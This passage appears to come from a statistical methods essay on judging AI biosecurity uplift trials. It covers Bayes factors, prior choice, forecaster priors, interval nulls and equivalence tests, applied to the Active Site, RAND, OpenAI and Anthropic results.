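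When the gap is measured in percentage points, the workflow result is more precise than the cell culture result, with a standard error of 3.8 points compared with 7.8. Hong and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −9.9 to 6.9 points for the workflow gap. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the LLM would not enable an extra 15% of novices to finish the workflow, but poor evidence on whether it would double the small number who can. Which effect matters more depends on the threat, and someone worried about a large pool of potential attackers might care about a doubling from a very low rate.

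An advantage of hard tasks is that they leave more room for the LLM to help, so Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend procedures that almost nobody in the internet arm can complete. This works if many people can complete the task with the LLM. If most of the LLM arm fails too, as in the Active Site trial, the pass counts provide little information about smaller effects.

Their remedy is to divide the procedure into segments and have each participant attempt every segment, even after failing an earlier one. In their pilot, each day's work depended on the day before, and five of the six first-attempt failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria and trigger production of the protein. Everyone who got past that day, one person in the internet arm and three in the LLM arm, also completed the third, so the pilot provides almost no data on whether the model helped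 with the last step.

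## Choosing the prior over effect sizes

The data on the nine people who completed the Active Site workflow give a Bayes factor of 13 with one prior and 2.2 with another. Both figures are calculated correctly. "The LLM helps" is too vague a hypothesis to predict any data. The prior makes it precise by assigning a probability to each size of uplift, assuming uplift exists. Changing the prior therefore changes the hypothesis being tested.

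According to Dienes, evidence supports the theory that most strongly predicted it, so the analyst has to work out what the theory predicts. A limit is often easier to find than a typical value. In his example, a researcher tests whether imagining a golf swing for 15 minutes a day improves the swing. Imagining it is unlikely to help more than practising it, so the measured benefit of real practice can serve as the largest plausible effect. An uplift trial could get a similar limit from a third group that works with a human expert.

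### How a wide prior produces support for the null

An analyst who wants to seem open-minded might choose a very wide prior, which gives some probability to almost any effect. But a wide enough prior makes the Bayes factor favor the null. The table uses a half-normal prior and the accuracy scores of OpenAI's experts, who did 0.88 points better with GPT-4. It again assumes the largest standard error consistent with OpenAI's footnote, 0.52 points.

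| Prior scale (points) | BF01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 245 |

The data are the same in every row, but widening the prior changes the result from weak evidence for uplift to overwhelming evidence against it. This is the Jeffreys–Lindley effect. As the prior spreads out, it puts less probability on effects near 0.88 points, which fit the data well, so the average likelihood under the uplift hypothesis falls. The likelihood under the null stays the same because the null contains only one value. Once the prior is much wider than the standard error, doubling its scale roughly doubles BF01, which can grow without limit.

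The priors in the last rows make no sense as hypotheses about uplift. OpenAI's scale runs from 1 to 10, so no effect can exceed 9 points, but a prior with a scale of 100 puts about 93% of its probability on effects larger than that.

The same effect occurs if the prior stays fixed and the sample grows. *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?* (Smithson, 2019) reproduces Lindley's 1957 example. With 16,818 observations and an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero, a significance test just rejects the null at the 0.05 level, while the Bayes factor favours the null by 19 to 1. The prior in that example is about 130 times as wide as the standard error.

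An analyst could get more null results to count as evidence of no effect by widening the prior. Pawel and colleagues show that the prior standard deviation would have to be almost 20, on a scale where 0.8 counts as a large effect, for as many of the cancer biology null results to reach a BF01 of 3 in both studies as had passed the "not significant" rule.

Narrowing the prior around zero makes the uplift hypothesis almost identical to the null, so BF01 approaches 1. Even a prior placed entirely on the observed effect of 0.88 points would give a BF01 of 0.25 for OpenAI's experts. A careless choice of width can therefore exaggerate the evidence for the null far more than the evidence for uplift.

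### Default, informed and non-local priors

A default prior has the same shape and width whatever the subject, so the analyst cannot adjust it to suit the result, and readers can compare Bayes factors across studies. *Informed Bayesian T-Tests* (Gronau, Ly and Wagenmakers, 2017) describes two requirements that Jeffreys set, both of which the default Cauchy prior meets. Data that contain no information should give a Bayes factor of exactly 1, and overwhelming data should give unlimited support for an effect.

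The drawback, as Dienes objects, is that the default may not match what anyone's theory predicts.

An informed prior is based on what an expert expects. Gronau and colleagues tried one on a well-known psychology experiment. In the original, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a kind of smile, rated cartoons as funnier than people who held it with their lips. Gronau and colleagues asked a social psychologist how large the effect would be if it existed, and used the answers as the basis for a prior to reanalyse a replication with 110 participants. In that replication, the smiling group gave slightly lower ratings. BF01 was 11.5 with the informed prior and 8.7 with the default prior.

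The informed prior gave stronger evidence because it concentrated on effects around 0.35 standard deviations and gave little probability to effects near zero, which are hard to tell apart from no effect. It missed Jeffreys's requirements only slightly, since completely uninformative data would give a Bayes factor of 0.98 or 1.02 instead of 1. A more serious concern is that the expert may be wrong. If a confident prior is centered on the wrong effect size, the uplift hypothesis becomes easy to reject, and the Bayes factor reflects the expert's mistake more than the AI's effect.

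Non-local priors give no probability density to an effect of exactly zero and very little to effects close to it. Pawel and colleagues list a 2010 proposal of this kind by Johnson and Rossell among the more advanced methods for measuring evidence that an effect is absent. One simple version multiplies a bell curve by the square of the effect size, which creates a dip at zero and a peak on either side. Ordinary priors are often densest near zero, which makes it hard to separate the uplift hypothesis from the null even with a good trial. A non-local prior removes that overlap, so evidence for a true null builds up faster. The drawback is that the uplift hypothesis then nearly excludes small effects, so if the true uplift is small, the trial may seem to support the null.

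The table compares the priors on the score data. The first three represent an expected effect of about 1 point. The non-local prior peaks at 1 point and covers only positive effects.

| Prior | RAND, LLM A | RAND, LLM B | OpenAI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| Normal, centred on 1 | 2.1 | 11 | 0.34 |
| Non-local, peak at 1 | 2.4 | 31 | 0.34 |
| Default Cauchy, positive effects only | 1.7 | 3.2 | 0.61 |

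The choice of prior hardly matters for LLM A and the OpenAI experts. For LLM B, whose estimate is negative, BF01 ranges from 3.2 to 31, depending on how much probability the prior gives to small positive effects. The figure of 31 also depends on treating the standard error as exactly known, which is unsafe with eight teams. The half-normal is the more cautious choice for a null result. Dienes notes that it makes the alternative hard to distinguish from the null, so a clear result is convincing despite this assumption.

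### What forecasters expected from the Active Site trial

The best way to avoid tailoring a prior to the result is to write it down before anyone knows the result. For the Active Site trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each arm would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median predictions were 12% for the internet arm and 27% for the LLM arm. The actual shares were 6.6% and 5.2%, respectively.

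These forecasts can be turned into hypotheses in two ways. The first takes both percentages literally and compares "12% in both arms" with "12% and 27%". The internet arm has the same predicted rate under both hypotheses and cancels out. In the LLM arm, four people succeeded and 73 failed:

BF01 = (0.12 / 0.27)⁴ × (0.88 / 0.73)⁷³ ≈ 33,000

The second way keeps only the ratio between the arms, 27 / 12 = 2.25, and fits the baseline rate to the data separately under each hypothesis. The null then has a rate of 5.9% in both arms, and the uplift hypothesis has rates of 3.6% and 8.0%. The data favour the null by only 3.4 to 1. As in the earlier tests of specific risk ratios, this figure is a likelihood ratio with a fitted baseline, so it approximates a Bayes factor.

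| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet and LLM arms | Support for the null, forecast baseline | Support for the null, ratio only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% and 27% | 33,000 | 3.4 |
| Superforecasters | 8% and 16% | 48 | 2.6 |
| Virologists | 30% and 40% | 24,000 | 1.3 |

The Bayes factors are large mostly because so few people succeeded. The uplift hypothesis, with success rates of 12% and 27%, predicts about 30 completions in total, and the null, with 12% in both arms, predicts about 18. Only nine people completed the workflow. Both predictions were too high, but the uplift prediction was much further off, so the Bayes factors strongly favor the null.

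The virologists' row makes this especially clear. They expected LLMs to raise the success rate by a third, an effect so modest that the trial could barely test it. The data still count against their literal forecast by 24,000 to 1 because their 30% baseline was far too high. This is good reason to abandon the belief that 27% or 40% of novices with LLMs would finish, but it is a conclusion about how difficult the laboratory work is. The much smaller numbers in the last column are the relevant evidence on whether LLMs help.

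The forecasts are an imperfect source for a prior even when only the ratio is used. The ratio of two medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual ratios. The forecasters were also predicting the trial's result, so their answers may allow for the possibility that LLMs make no difference. A prior for the uplift hypothesis should leave that possibility out, because the null already covers it.

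### The optimism of forecasters

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts for 100 projects, 66 of which had results, and found that forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average. The average forecast was nevertheless a good guide to which effects would be larger. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. Hong and colleagues see the low completion rates in their trial as consistent with this overestimation.

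The virologists' results are also consistent with this. The virologists know more about laboratory work than the superforecasters do, but their forecasts were further from the outcome. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy.

Survey format can also affect forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, randomly varied the format of their surveys and found that answers were mostly stable, but forecasts were higher when the slider had a wider range. An uplift survey that offers answers up to a hundredfold improvement may therefore produce a wider prior than one that stops at tenfold.

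An optimistic prior makes a null result look stronger than it is, because large effects are easier to rule out. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts towards more realistic values and giving more weight to forecasters with a good record. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which hosted their surveys, says that combining forecasts from even a small group helps. If an analyst halves the forecast effect on a logarithmic scale, so that a ratio of 2.25 becomes 1.5, the Bayes factor for the null in the workflow result falls from 3.4 to 1.5.

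Halving is only an illustration. The amount of shrinkage has to come from other studies, because using the Active Site result both to correct a prior and to test it would count the data twice. It is also unclear how well evidence from social science carries over to AI. Shrinkage corrects for overestimation, but Parry and colleagues note that AI models' benchmark scores have outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations. After learning the result, their forecasters predicted that 7% of the LLM arm would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. A prior based on those figures might underestimate newer models.

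### From an expert's quantiles to a prior

Quantiles show how unsure an expert is, which a single number such as "a ratio of 2" does not. A quantile is a value that the true effect has a stated probability of falling below, and the median is the 50% quantile. Parry and colleagues published medians for the trial forecasts but no quantiles from individual forecasters, so the example below uses an invented expert and applies that expert's answers to the real workflow result.

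1. **Set the question.** The analyst asks for the ratio of the two success rates and tells the expert to assume that the LLM does help. Gronau and colleagues stressed the same condition to their psychologist, to keep the possibility of no effect out of the prior. They also asked her to ignore a failed replication that she knew about.
2. **Ask for the median.** The expert thinks the true ratio is as likely to be above 2 as below it.
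3. **Ask for the spread.** The expert gives a 25% probability to a ratio below 1.5 and a 25% probability to a ratio above 2.7.
4. **Take natural logarithms.** The three answers become 0.41, 0.69 and 0.99. The outer two are almost equally far from the middle one, so a bell curve centred on 0.69 is a reasonable fit.
5. **Find the width.** In a bell curve, half of the probability lies within 0.674 standard deviations of the centre. The standard deviation is therefore (0.99 − 0.41) / (2 × 0.674), or about 0.44 before rounding the logarithms.
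6. **Check the curve with the expert.** It implies a 5% probability that the ratio is above 4.1 and a 6% probability that it is below 1. If the first figure seems wrong to the expert, the answers need revising. The part below 1 contradicts the assumption that the LLM helps, so the analyst cuts it off and scales up the rest.

The check in the last step is worth doing carefully. Gronau and colleagues' expert first gave a median of 0.35 standard deviations, with a third of the probability below 0.25 and a third above 0.45. After an hour's work with graphical software, the final prior had the same centre but was roughly half as wide, with the corresponding points at about 0.30 and 0.40.

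The Bayes factor then follows from Pawel and colleagues' formula for a bell curve centred on any value m:

BF01 = √(1 + τ²/s²) × exp(−½ × [d²/s² − (d − m)²/(s² + τ²)])

For the workflow, the logarithm of the observed risk ratio is d = −0.24, with standard error s = 0.65. A normal prior on the log risk ratio with mean m = 0.69 and standard deviation τ = 0.44 gives a BF01 of 2.3, and cutting off the part of the prior below a risk ratio of 1 raises it to 2.5. If the analyst keeps that cutoff and the same τ but halves the expert's median on the logarithmic scale to allow for optimism, BF01 falls to 1.7.

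If several experts disagree, the analyst can average the likelihoods that their priors produce. The analyst still needs to ask each expert how uncertain they are, because the range of the experts' medians doesn't measure this. For the 2030 repeat, the middle half of forecasters predicted success rates between 8% and 15%, but a forecaster who predicted 11% may consider 3% or 30% quite possible.

### Sensitivity analysis

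Reasonable people might choose different priors, even when they choose carefully, so a sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation across a range of priors and shows where the conclusion changes. The next table does this for two Active Site outcomes, using a half-normal prior on the logarithm of the odds ratio and a normal approximation. The second column expresses the scale of each prior as an odds ratio. The prior gives a 50% probability that the LLM multiplies the odds of success by more than this number.

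| Prior scale | Median multiplier | BF01, full workflow | BF01, cell culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 29 | 9.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 850 | 19 | 3.5 |

The forecasts and the trial's plan help narrow this range. For the workflow, the virologists' medians imply an odds ratio of 1.6, those of all forecasters 2.7, and the researchers' planning assumptions 2.9. Setting the scale to the expected effect therefore puts it between about 0.4 and 1.1. Across those scales, BF01 ranges from 1.4 to 2.3 for the workflow and from 0.35 to 0.45 for cell culture. The planners expected the LLMs to raise the cell culture success rate only from 53% to 58%, and a scale based on that forecast gives a BF01 of 0.49.

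It is also possible to work backwards and ask which priors would support a given conclusion. Bartoš and colleagues call this a reverse-Bayes approach. The following ranges are for half-normal priors, with the standard errors treated as known:

| Result | Conclusion | Prior scales for which it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site, full workflow | BF01 is below 3 | Up to 1.5 (median multiplier of 2.7) |
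| Active Site, cell culture | Data favour uplift | Up to 2.8 (median multiplier of 6.4) |
| RAND, LLM A | BF01 is below 3 | Up to 2.3 points |
| RAND, LLM B | BF01 is above 3 | From about 0.5 points |
| OpenAI experts | Data favour uplift | Up to about 4 points |

The workflow result gives a BF01 above 10 only if the prior puts a 50% probability on LLMs multiplying the odds of success by more than 35. Few people held such a view in mid-2025, so it is not fair to call that result "strong evidence of no uplift". The conclusion for LLM A is also secure. RAND's internet teams averaged 3.5 on a scale that ends at 9, so uplift could not exceed 5.5 points, and a typical uplift of several points would have meant turning seriously flawed plans into good ones.

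Evidence from another field suggests that moderate changes to the prior seldom change the overall results much. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* covers 12 studies with 55 non-significant effects. In the main analysis, 42 of the 55 Bayes factors were inconclusive (between ⅓ and 3). Including the significant effects, 56% of all the Bayes factors were inconclusive, and the share was 63% when the researchers used a range of other expected effect sizes.

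### The objection that Bayes factors are arbitrary

Bartoš and colleagues say the most common criticism of Bayes factors is that they depend on how the analyst specifies the hypotheses. In their own example, the atrial fibrillation trial, replacing the investigators' planned effect with a default prior cuts the support for no effect from more than 1,000 to 6.7. With the prior most favourable to screening, the data support a benefit by 7.5 to 1.

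In a 2019 review, Tendeiro and Kiers listed this sensitivity among the problems with Bayesian tests of null hypotheses. Smithson lists Andrew Gelman and colleagues among statisticians who do not endorse Bayes factors for continuous quantities such as effect sizes, and notes that some others prefer credible intervals.

OpenAI's data illustrate the case for intervals. With a normal prior centred on zero, increasing the scale from 10 points to 100 leaves the 95% credible interval for the experts' uplift at roughly −0.1 to 1.9 points but raises BF01 from 4.7 to 47. The prior's scale can therefore determine the Bayes factor while barely affecting the estimate. An analyst who picks a wide prior because it is harmless for estimation will get a misleading test.

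Defenders of Bayes factors reply that sensitivity to the prior is appropriate, because hypotheses that predict different effects should receive different support from the same data. In a response to Tendeiro and Kiers, van Ravenzwaaij and Wagenmakers argued that several of the supposed problems are advantages. Dienes adds that the alternatives, power calculations and intervals, also need similar judgements. They can support a null only if someone specifies the smallest effect that matters, which he considers one of the hardest parts of a theory to determine.

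The reply is convincing when the prior represents a hypothesis that somebody holds. It does not justify a single Bayes factor calculated from an unexplained default prior, where the objection is strongest. The uplift trials fall between these cases. For Active Site, the Bayes factors vary by less than a factor of two across the priors suggested by existing forecasts and planning assumptions. The Bayes factor for RAND's LLM B result varies about tenfold across four ordinary priors, so no single figure for it deserves much trust.

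### When a third hypothesis fits better than both

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, and the one it favours may still be a poor one. In Smithson's example, one of two possible outcomes occurs in 524 of 985 trials (53.2%). The null is a true rate of 50%, and the alternative treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable. BF01 is 3.3, which would count as substantial evidence for the null. Yet the data are more than three times as probable under any specific rate between about 51.0% and 55.3% as under 50%. The Bayes factor favours the null because the alternative spreads most of its probability over rates that fit the data very poorly, even though it also includes the rates that fit best.

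The forecasts for Active Site produce a more extreme case. The data favour "12% in both arms" over "12% and 27%" by 33,000 to 1. But a hypothesis with the same 2.25-fold uplift and a lower baseline, 3.6% in the internet arm and 8.0% in the LLM arm, fits the results almost eight times as well as "12% in both arms". The 33,000 to 1 ratio therefore does not rule out a doubling from a realistic baseline. The best fit with equal rates, 5.9% in both arms, fits 3.4 times as well as "3.6% and 8.0%". These new rates come from the data, so the comparisons show how poor the original pair of hypotheses was but do not measure evidence for the new ones.

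Smithson finds that the problem is most likely with large samples and small effects. With 5,000 observations and a true null, about 13% of samples would favour the null over a vague alternative and some specific effect over the null, each by at least 3 to 1. In an ordinary comparison of scores, both can happen only if the estimate is at least 1.5 standard errors from zero and the prior is at least roughly nine times as wide as the standard error. For RAND's LLM A, that would mean a prior scale of about 6 points, which is far wider than any sensible choice. A wrong assumption about the baseline is a greater danger in small uplift trials.

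Smithson proposes comparing the null with a range of specific effects instead of one vague alternative, as in the earlier tests of the workflow result against risk ratios from 1.25 to 5. These comparisons do not depend on a prior over effect sizes, and readers can look up the result for the size of uplift that concerns them.

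## Testing "no meaningful uplift" instead of "no uplift at all"

The decision to release a model doesn't depend on whether its uplift is exactly zero. If access to an LLM raised a pass rate from 30% to 31%, a trial with 50,000 people per arm would almost certainly reject the point null of zero uplift, but few people would change their view of the risk. *Bayes factor approaches for testing interval null hypotheses* (Morey and Rouder, 2011) raises this problem for psychology. A theory may hold only approximately, and with enough data a point null test will reject it because of deviations too small to matter.

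Small trials rarely reject any hypothesis, and even when one provides evidence against zero uplift, that isn't necessarily evidence for a dangerous uplift. The same trial can provide evidence for some uplift and against a large one. It is more useful to compare the hypothesis that uplift is below a threshold with the hypothesis that it is above it.

The analyst must choose the threshold for meaningful uplift before seeing the data. Ruling out a large effect is easier than ruling out a small one, so an analyst who knows the result can nearly always find a threshold that makes the model look safe, or one that leaves the question open.

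### The thresholds developers have used

Few published thresholds exist. In a July 2025 comparison of seven AI companies, the Future of Life Institute credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

After its 2024 trial, OpenAI said it did not know what level of increased access to information would be dangerous, and it expected that level to change with the technology for turning information into physical threats. OpenAI applied its accuracy cut-off of 8 out of 10 to individual answers and did not specify how many more people would have to reach that score for the uplift to matter. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, but on most tasks too few people scored 9 or 10 for a useful analysis.

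Anthropic has published numerical thresholds for several trials, and they have changed over time:

| Model and task | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, plan for acquiring a biological weapon | Up to 2.8 times the internet arm's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, protocol for reconstructing a virus | More than 2 times the internet arm's score, or fewer than 4.5 of 18 possible critical failures | 1.97 times; 5.8 failures |
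| Claude Mythos Preview, protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA | Fewer than 1.8 of 18 possible critical failures | 4.3 failures |

The first pair of thresholds came from what Anthropic calls its threat analysis. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, object that readers cannot tell how Anthropic arrived at the thresholds. The internet arm averaged 25%, so five times that would be 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic's alternative criterion for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, has the same problem if it means the gap between the two averages, because 25% plus 80 points is 105%.

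Opus 4 scored below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for stricter protections. That was sensible, because an estimate below a threshold does not show that the true effect is below it. Anthropic reports the two averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the ±13% is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.6. If it is a standard error, the interval is much wider.

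For Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered its thresholds in advance and described them as highly conservative, since even one critical failure would probably ruin a protocol. The ratio depends heavily on the comparison group. Participants with the model scored 0.668, about 1.97 times the internet arm's implied average of about 0.339. If the internet arm had averaged 0.334, the ratio would have reached 2. Participants in this trial had four days, while those in an earlier trial with Opus 4 had two, and the internet arm in that trial averaged about 0.27. Anthropic therefore compared each model with the internet arm from its own trial.

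The threshold for Mythos Preview does not depend on the internet arm's results. Anthropic reports that the 12 participants with that model wrote significantly better protocols than the six with only the internet, but were still far from the threshold. A model can therefore provide statistically significant uplift without bringing people to a level the developer considers notable. But a limit on critical failures measures how well people perform with the model, without isolating how much the model helped. If the internet arm had averaged 1.5 failures, a model that contributed nothing could have met the criterion.

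More recently, Anthropic has relied on written descriptions as well as numbers. In a trial of Mythos 5, external experts used an Anthropic uplift rubric to grade the work of seven chemists who had the model and three who had only the internet. For the expert ratings of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defines a score of 0 as nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search and 4 as rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. These descriptions are easier to relate to a threat than "2.8 times", but they leave more to the graders' judgement.

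### Ratios, differences and odds ratios

The same threshold can be strict for a difficult task and lenient for an easy one. The table shows the success rate that the LLM arm would need in order to reach each of three thresholds:

| Threshold | Baseline rate of 5% | Baseline rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the success rate | 10% | 100% |
| Twice the odds of success | 9.5% | 66.7% |
| 10 percentage points more | 15% | 60% |

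If the baseline success rate is 5%, doubling the rate and doubling the odds are nearly the same, and a gain of 10 points is the hardest threshold to reach because it means tripling the rate. If the baseline is 50%, a gain of 10 points is the easiest to reach, and doubling the rate would require everyone in the LLM arm to succeed. Multiplying the baseline by Anthropic's 2.8 would give 14% in the first case and an impossible 140% in the second.

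Researchers therefore need to choose whether to set the threshold in percentage points or as a ratio, as well as how large to make it, and to check what it would mean if their guess about the baseline is wrong. In the Active Site trial, a threshold of 10 percentage points would have meant a rate about 1.5 times the planned baseline of 18.8%, but 2.5 times the actual baseline of 6.6%.

Medical researchers often use much stricter thresholds. According to Pawel and colleagues, cancer trials commonly count two treatments as equivalent only if the odds or hazard ratio is below 1.3, and tests of whether two versions of a drug are equivalent use 1.25. A developer who accepts any uplift up to 2.8 times is making a much weaker claim than "no effect".

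### The interval Bayes factor

Morey and Rouder developed Bayes factors in which the null hypothesis covers a range of negligible effects. For uplift, the natural range is everything below the threshold, including negative effects, because a model that makes people worse provides no meaningful uplift either. If T is the threshold, then:

BF01 = [P(uplift < T | data) / P(uplift ≥ T | data)] ÷ [P(uplift < T) / P(uplift ≥ T)]

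The first bracket is the posterior odds that uplift is below the threshold, and the second is the prior odds. Both come from a single prior that covers effects on either side of the threshold, so the analyst doesn't need a separate prior for each hypothesis.

RAND's LLM A provides an example, with an estimate of d = 0.12 points and a standard error of s = 0.69. The threshold is 1 point, chosen only for illustration, and the prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a scale of τ = 1 point. The posterior is then also a bell curve:

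- Posterior mean: d × τ² / (τ² + s²) = 0.12 × 1 / 1.476 = 0.08
- Posterior standard deviation: s × τ / √(τ² + s²) = 0.69 / 1.215 = 0.57
- Prior probability of uplift below 1 point: Φ(1) = 0.841, or odds of 5.3
- Posterior probability: Φ((1 − 0.08) / 0.57) = 0.947, or odds of 17.9
- BF01: 17.9 / 5.3 = 3.4

Using a t-distribution to allow for the small number of teams lowers this to 3.0. The normal formula also gives 3.0 if the standard error is calculated from RAND's p-value instead of from the scores.

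The two-sided test of the point null gave a Bayes factor of 1.7 with the same prior. The interval Bayes factor is higher because its alternative hypothesis no longer includes small effects. An uplift of 0.3 points fits the data about as well as zero does, but an uplift of 1 point or more fits less well.

The 95% posterior probability of "no meaningful uplift" partly reflects the prior, which had already put 84% of its probability below the threshold. The Bayes factor of 3.0 measures only how much the data shifted the odds. Someone who began with even odds on meaningful uplift, and accepted the shape of the prior on each side of the threshold, would end up at 75% for "no meaningful uplift".

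The result depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold (points) | BF01 for LLM A, normal | BF01 for LLM A, t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 1.5 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 63 | 17 |

The same eight teams therefore provide almost no evidence against an uplift of half a point or more, but strong evidence against one of 2 points or more. In the table, the t-distribution matters most for high thresholds, where the result depends on the tails.

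An interval Bayes factor still depends on the prior scale, but a very wide prior inflates it less than it inflates a point-null Bayes factor. With a threshold of 1 point, widening the scale to 100 points raises the normal BF01 only to 8.7, and no scale can raise it above about 8.9. The point-null BF01 had no such limit because a wide prior spread out only the alternative, whereas here it spreads out both hypotheses.

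An estimate below the threshold does not always support "no meaningful uplift". Experts in OpenAI's trial scored 0.88 points higher with GPT-4, which is below a 1-point threshold. With the same prior and the largest standard error consistent with OpenAI's footnote, 0.52 points, BF01 is 0.56, slightly in favour of uplift above 1 point. This happens because "below 1 point" also covers zero and negative effects, which fit an estimate of 0.88 poorly. If the prior allows only positive effects, BF01 is 1.3, so the trial gives little evidence about which side of the threshold the uplift is on.

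### The equivalence test

An equivalence test addresses a similar question with p-values. The usual version is two one-sided tests (TOST), which the psychologist Daniël Lakens has promoted widely. As *baymedr* explains, the researcher first defines an interval of effects too small to matter, from −Δ to +Δ. The researcher then uses one test to try to reject effects below the interval and the other to try to reject effects above it. If both tests reject, the researcher declares the effect practically equivalent to zero.

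An equivalence test reverses the roles of the hypotheses in an ordinary significance test. Its null hypothesis is that a meaningful effect exists, so a small, noisy trial leads to "not shown to be equivalent" instead of "no effect found". This suits OpenAI's concern about false negatives, because the test limits the risk of declaring that a model provides no meaningful uplift when it does.

For uplift, only the test against large positive effects is strictly necessary. With a normal approximation, its p-value is Φ((d − Δ) / s). For LLM A and a margin of 1 point this is Φ(−0.88 / 0.69) = 0.10, or 0.12 with a t-distribution. The test therefore does not rule out an uplift of 1 point. The next table compares the methods for both of RAND's models, using the t-distribution throughout:

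| Method, with a threshold of 1 point | LLM A | LLM B |
|---|---|---|
| Interval BF01 | 3.0 | 60 |
| Test against uplift of 1 point or more | p = 0.12 | p = 0.006 |
| Both one-sided tests (larger p-value) | p = 0.12 | p = 0.18 |
| 95% credible interval, prior scale 1 | −1.1 to 1.3 | −1.3 to 0.5 |

For LLM B, the Bayes factor and the single test both indicate that an uplift of 1 point is unlikely. The full equivalence test fails because LLM B may have lowered scores by more than 1 point, which is irrelevant to misuse. An analyst who applies the standard two-sided procedure without considering the direction of the effect would call this result inconclusive. With only four teams per arm, the figure of 60 is only a rough guide.

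The full test could not have succeeded for LLM A whatever the estimate. It succeeds only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins of −1 and 1, and with a standard error of 0.69 and so few teams, that interval extends 1.34 points on either side of the estimate.

Some researchers set the margin as a fraction of the standard deviation observed in the trial. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, object that this makes the test invalid, because a hypothesis cannot depend on the data that will test it. The margin's size in points also varies with the observed standard deviation, a drawback it shares with the default t-test's prior scale. Half a standard deviation would be about 0.5 points for RAND's LLM A but 0.3 for LLM B.

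### Credible intervals and the Active Site trial

A third option is to report the range of plausible effects and let readers compare it with their own threshold. The psychologist John Kruschke and others advocate a version in which the analyst defines a region of practical equivalence and checks whether the 95% credible interval is entirely inside it, entirely outside it or partly inside and partly outside. If the interval is partly inside and partly outside, the trial has not settled the question. By this rule, the result for LLM A is inconclusive at a threshold of 1 point because the interval extends to 1.3.

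The methods are closely related. With a flat prior and a known standard error, the posterior probability that LLM A's uplift exceeds 1 point is 10%, equal to the p-value from the normal test. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) links Kruschke's procedure to the interval Bayes factor, which people had treated as a separate method. Because of this link, an analyst can obtain the Bayes factor without custom software for marginal likelihoods.

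The 95% confidence interval for the Active Site workflow's risk ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, excludes a tripling of the success rate but not a doubling. The next table applies the other methods to the same result, using a normal approximation and, for the Bayes factor, a bell-curve prior on the logarithm of the risk ratio with a scale of 1:

| Threshold for the risk ratio | BF01 for uplift below it | One-sided p-value | Inside the 95% interval? |
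|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 3 | 15 | 0.02 | No |

All three methods give stronger evidence against a tripling than against a doubling. The Bayes factor against a doubling is 5.3, above the usual cut-off of 3, but the test and the interval do not exclude a doubling at their usual levels.

The pooled model's interval for a typical single task, a different quantity, coincidentally also has an upper limit of 2.62. For the workflow itself, Hong and colleagues report a pooled estimate of 1.32, with a credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval also excludes a tripling but not a doubling.

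The cell culture result shows why "no uplift" and "no meaningful uplift" need separate tests. Against a point null of no uplift, BF01 is 0.44, which is weak evidence that LLMs helped. But if meaningful uplift means at least tripling the odds of success (raising the success rate from 55% to about 79%), BF01 is 4.3, which is moderate evidence that LLMs did not help that much.

### The replication studies analysed with both methods

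Pawel and colleagues applied both equivalence tests and Bayes factors to the 15 null results from the cancer biology project. Their equivalence margin was 0.74 standard deviations, which a standard textbook on equivalence testing classifies as liberal. Even so, only four of the 15 results passed the equivalence test in both the original study and the repeat, compared with 11 under the "not significant" rule and one under the Bayes factor criterion.

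The margin would have to exceed 2 standard deviations for 11 results to pass the equivalence test. Pawel and colleagues consider any margin above 1 standard deviation unrealistic, and fewer than half of the results pass with a margin below that.

The evidence was mostly ambiguous under both methods. In the pair with very few subjects, the equivalence tests gave p-values of 0.75 and 0.88, and the Bayes factors were close to 1. The pair with Bayes factors of 5 and 4.1 narrowly missed the equivalence criterion, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04. Pawel and colleagues warn against reading much into such near misses, since p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 represent almost the same evidence.

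The methods gave clearly different results for three effects from one large study and its replication. These effects passed the equivalence test even though the data were incompatible with an effect of exactly zero.

Bayes factors and equivalence tests disagreed more sharply on four null results from psychology and experimental philosophy, each paired with a repeat study. In three of the pairs, neither study found a significant effect, and the Bayes factors gave substantial or strong support for an effect of exactly zero. None of these three passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2, because their confidence intervals were too wide. Only the fourth pair passed, and its repeat study had found an effect that was clearly not zero but was negligible in size.

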